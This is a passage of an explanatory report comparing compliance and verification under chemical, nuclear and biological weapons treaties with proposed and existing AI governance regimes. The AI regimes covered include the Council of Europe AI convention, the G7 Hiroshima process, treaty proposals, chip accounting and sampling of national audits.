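The treaty let the other parties suspend a late state's rights, recommend collective measures against it or take the matter to the United Nations. According to the 2014 article, the Executive Council did not consider this route viable. In December 2011 the Conference instead used its general powers to require each late state to submit a detailed plan with a completion date, report regularly on progress and receive visits from other members' representatives. The article's subtitle calls this "an informal noncompliance procedure", because the decision did not formally find any state in breach.

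The decision passed by 101 votes to one, with only Iran against. Iran wanted the Conference to recognise that the late states were not complying, report them to the United Nations and set a very short period for destroying their remaining weapons. Its objection had a legal basis, since the treaty allowed no extension beyond 2012.

### Why the treaty survived the delay

Inspection made the delay tolerable because other governments knew how much Russia and the United States still had and could see the amount falling each year. If either country had decided to keep its weapons, inspectors would have seen the destruction stop. Both countries were also late, so neither could accuse the other without admitting its own breach. Suspending their rights would have angered two of the treaty's most important members without speeding up the destruction.

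Money mattered too. In 2002 the G8 countries promised up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and destroy dangerous weapons and materials, including Russia's chemical weapons. Many of the poor states that fell behind on their health capacities had no comparable help.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have treated deception more severely than lateness. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American military action, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Investigators later found that its air force had used such weapons after it joined, and inspectors found gaps in its declaration. In April 2021 the parties suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

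The main limit of verification, as Syria's case also shows, is that inspectors can confirm the destruction of a declared stock much more easily than they can find an undeclared one. In March 2018, five months after Russia finished destroying its declared weapons, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Any party to the treaty may demand a short-notice *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared embarrassment from a failed search or retaliation from the target.

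### Nuclear safeguards: accounts, inspectors and referral

Nuclear safeguards have no final date, because a state may keep nuclear material for peaceful use indefinitely. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it has been used to make a bomb.

The check resembles a bank reconciliation. The state records the opening stock *B*, receipts *R*, shipments *S* and closing stock *E*. The *material unaccounted for* is:

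*MUF* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg. It should have 480 kg at the end, but it counts 477 kg, so 3 kg are missing. That is less than the 8 kg the IAEA uses as the amount from which someone could make a bomb, though inspectors would still want an explanation. Large plants are harder to check. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten times the bomb quantity. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and samples.

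Accounting cannot reveal material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the *Additional Protocol*, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. It requires states to declare activities such as mining uranium and making centrifuges. It also gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours'.

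If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has not complied, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The Board had also reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Reporting a state has little effect if its government accepts isolation or a permanent member of the Council protects it.

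The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, from compulsory safeguards. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the countries where most frontier developers work.

### Biological weapons: annual reports that nobody verifies

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987 its parties have exchanged annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are due each April, and nobody verifies them or penalises a state that sends none.

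For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the parties filed a report. The share passed half only in the 2020s, when there were more than 180 parties. Some governments also share their reports only with other parties, so outside researchers cannot check them for inconsistencies.

The Soviet Union filed reports under the Biological Weapons Convention in the late 1980s while running a vast secret weapons programme that violated it. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a protocol to add declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could detect violations and feared they would expose its companies' secrets. AI developers could raise both objections to mandatory audits.

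Unverified reports have some use. Governments can learn from them whom to contact, and a false statement can later embarrass whoever made it. But the reports cannot reassure a state with serious reason to suspect its neighbour.

### What the international AI instruments have produced

The closest thing to an AI treaty with a reporting duty is the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and how it deals with risks from private companies.

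These reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which decides their format and can make recommendations. The Conference has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Each party sets up its own independent body to oversee compliance, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

The convention also leaves out much frontier development. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack might fall within that exception, but the convention doesn't require developers to submit unreleased models to an auditor.

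The convention is not in force, so it has produced no reports. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, by the Council of Europe's count. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported in late September that only the EU had ratified it. If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May 2027, and the first reports might not be due until 2029.

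Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose work Portfolio describes, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is binding in form, but for now it mostly lets governments express support for AI rules based on human rights. General treaty law does oblige signatories not to defeat its purpose. Going further requires ratification, which may mean new legislation. Some governments may also fear that the Conference will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate while competitors accept no such limit. The EU could move first because its AI Act already covered much of what the convention requires.

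The G7 chose voluntary reports from companies instead. In October 2023 it agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on how companies follow the code, covering subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered in the first round. Their answers are published, which makes it easier to compare companies' stated practices. However, the OECD does not verify the answers, and a company faces no formal consequence for declining to respond.

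China has sponsored its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that 38 countries have signed its founding agreement, which opened for signature in Shanghai in July 2026. The site lists the organisation's tasks as joint projects, exchanges of technology and experience, and coordination of national strategies, and does not mention inspection.

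### Proposals for an AI safety treaty

Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stronger agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds that most would regulate models above a threshold of training compute. The suggested thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 in American state laws. Some proposals would also ban the largest models or set a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory could build models.

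The proposals differ on who must prove what. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that could persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make the developer prove that its model is safe, as in other high-risk industries, although they accept that nobody can yet prove this fully.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with separate audits for separate risks:

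- National AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and governance, including its safety culture. The IAEA already assesses safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff.
- Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses.
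- Inspectors would visit developers and data centres, either routinely or after a challenge.

If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state responsible would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could be effective only with both the United States and China.

Under this plan, public tests would have to convince an institute that a model posed no unacceptable risk, but the UK institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The recommendations set no dates and leave enforcement to states that might want to protect their own developers. Two of the three authors work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, so their preference for strong measures is unsurprising.

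### National laws and treaties compared

| Regime | Who reports | Who checks | Who may grant more time | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Private auditor that the developer hires | Only legislators, by changing the act | Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Developer | European Commission, if it chooses | Only legislators, by changing the act | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction of the model |
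| Chemical Weapons Convention | State | OPCW inspectors | Conference of the parties, to April 2012 at the latest | Loss of rights, collective measures or referral to the UN |
| Nuclear safeguards | State | IAEA inspectors | Nobody; the duty is continuous | Report to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention reports | State | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing for a missing report |
| International Health Regulations | State | Nobody, unless the state invites experts | Formerly the state itself, then WHO's Director-General | No penalty |
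| Council of Europe AI convention (not in force) | State | National oversight bodies | No provision | Recommendations and negotiation |
| Hiroshima process | Company, voluntarily | Nobody | Not applicable | Nothing |

Illinois, like the arms control treaties, requires an outside check, but its auditor depends on the company it examines, whereas an OPCW inspector does not work for the state under inspection.

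### Where the comparison breaks down

A state has far more power over a company than a treaty body has over a state. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and officials can keep its product off the market. A company can move abroad, but it may lose customers and staff. A state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice, or the Council of Europe's AI convention with little more than three months'. Syria gave up its declared weapons because powerful governments threatened it; the OPCW had no power to force it. A national audit regime therefore has much stronger means of enforcement than the treaties did, provided officials are willing to use them.

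Governments also wanted to get rid of most of their chemical weapons, which were expensive to store and of limited military use. Frontier AI earns companies billions of dollars, and governments expect it to bring economic and military advantages, so a country would give up much more by pausing a leading model than by destroying old chemical weapons.

The other major difference is that inspectors can measure disarmament as a percentage but cannot do the same for a model's safety. A report that a country has destroyed 60% of its sarin has a clear meaning, and the destruction is permanent. Even the nuclear accounting equation fails for model weights, because anyone with access can copy them without reducing the original stock, so the accounts would still balance after a theft.

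Computing hardware is more suitable. Inspectors could apply the same equation to AI chips, counting those a company started with, bought, sold and still has. They would also need to set the number of missing chips that would matter, like the IAEA's 8 kg threshold. Suppose one chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. In 90 days it performs about 7.8 × 10^21, so a secret 90-day training run of 10^26 operations would need almost 13,000 chips. If the threshold were 10^24 operations, about 130 chips would be enough.

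A lower threshold covers more models but requires a much more precise count of chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips might lose track of 130 through ordinary breakage and poor records, but 13,000 missing chips would be hard to explain innocently. More efficient chips or a longer training run would reduce both numbers. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, monitoring devices in the chips.

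Even perfect records of chips would show only who could have trained a large model. Someone would still have to test the model and examine how its developer controls it.

### National audits as the base of a treaty

The existing treaties already rely on national systems. The IAEA checks accounts that each state keeps, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to pass laws binding its own citizens and companies. Under an AI treaty, each country could likewise audit its own developers, and international inspectors could check those audits. Scholefield and colleagues expect that countries would need to recognise one another's test results, because a developer's home country may be the only one with the necessary access and security clearances.

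Building national audits first would also produce trained auditors and evidence about which checks work, even if no treaty follows. The World Internet Conference report, which Chinese and British researchers co-led, calls for countries to coordinate evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. Today's laws would provide little of that evidence. In Illinois, a company can stop its auditor from taking copies, and the state receives a redacted report, so a foreign inspector would have almost nothing to re-examine. A country that hoped to join a treaty later could require developers to keep a sealed copy of the auditor's evidence for inspectors.

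States might shield their own companies from inspectors. In its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Governments would be more tempted to do this with AI, because an unfavorable audit could end a national champion's lead. A government might license lenient auditors, classify an embarrassing result or delay access until the company had corrected a fault.

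Repeating a random sample of national audits would make it riskier for a government to cover up failures. If an international team repeated one audit in five, a government that covered up one failure a year would have about a 33% chance of escaping detection for five years (0.8^5). If the team repeated half of them, that chance would fall to about 3%. Both figures assume that the government lets the team in and that the second audit always finds the failure, which is optimistic when auditors must judge whether a safeguard is adequate.

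Governments will not readily admit foreign experts to a laboratory whose secrets are worth billions. Inspectors could work on the company's premises under strict security rules, as the Illinois auditor may have to, and a treaty could limit them to repeating agreed tests and comparing records. Reciprocity may be the best incentive to admit inspectors. The United States and China would each like to protect their own companies and inspect the other's, and a government that refused inspectors at home could hardly expect the other to let them in.
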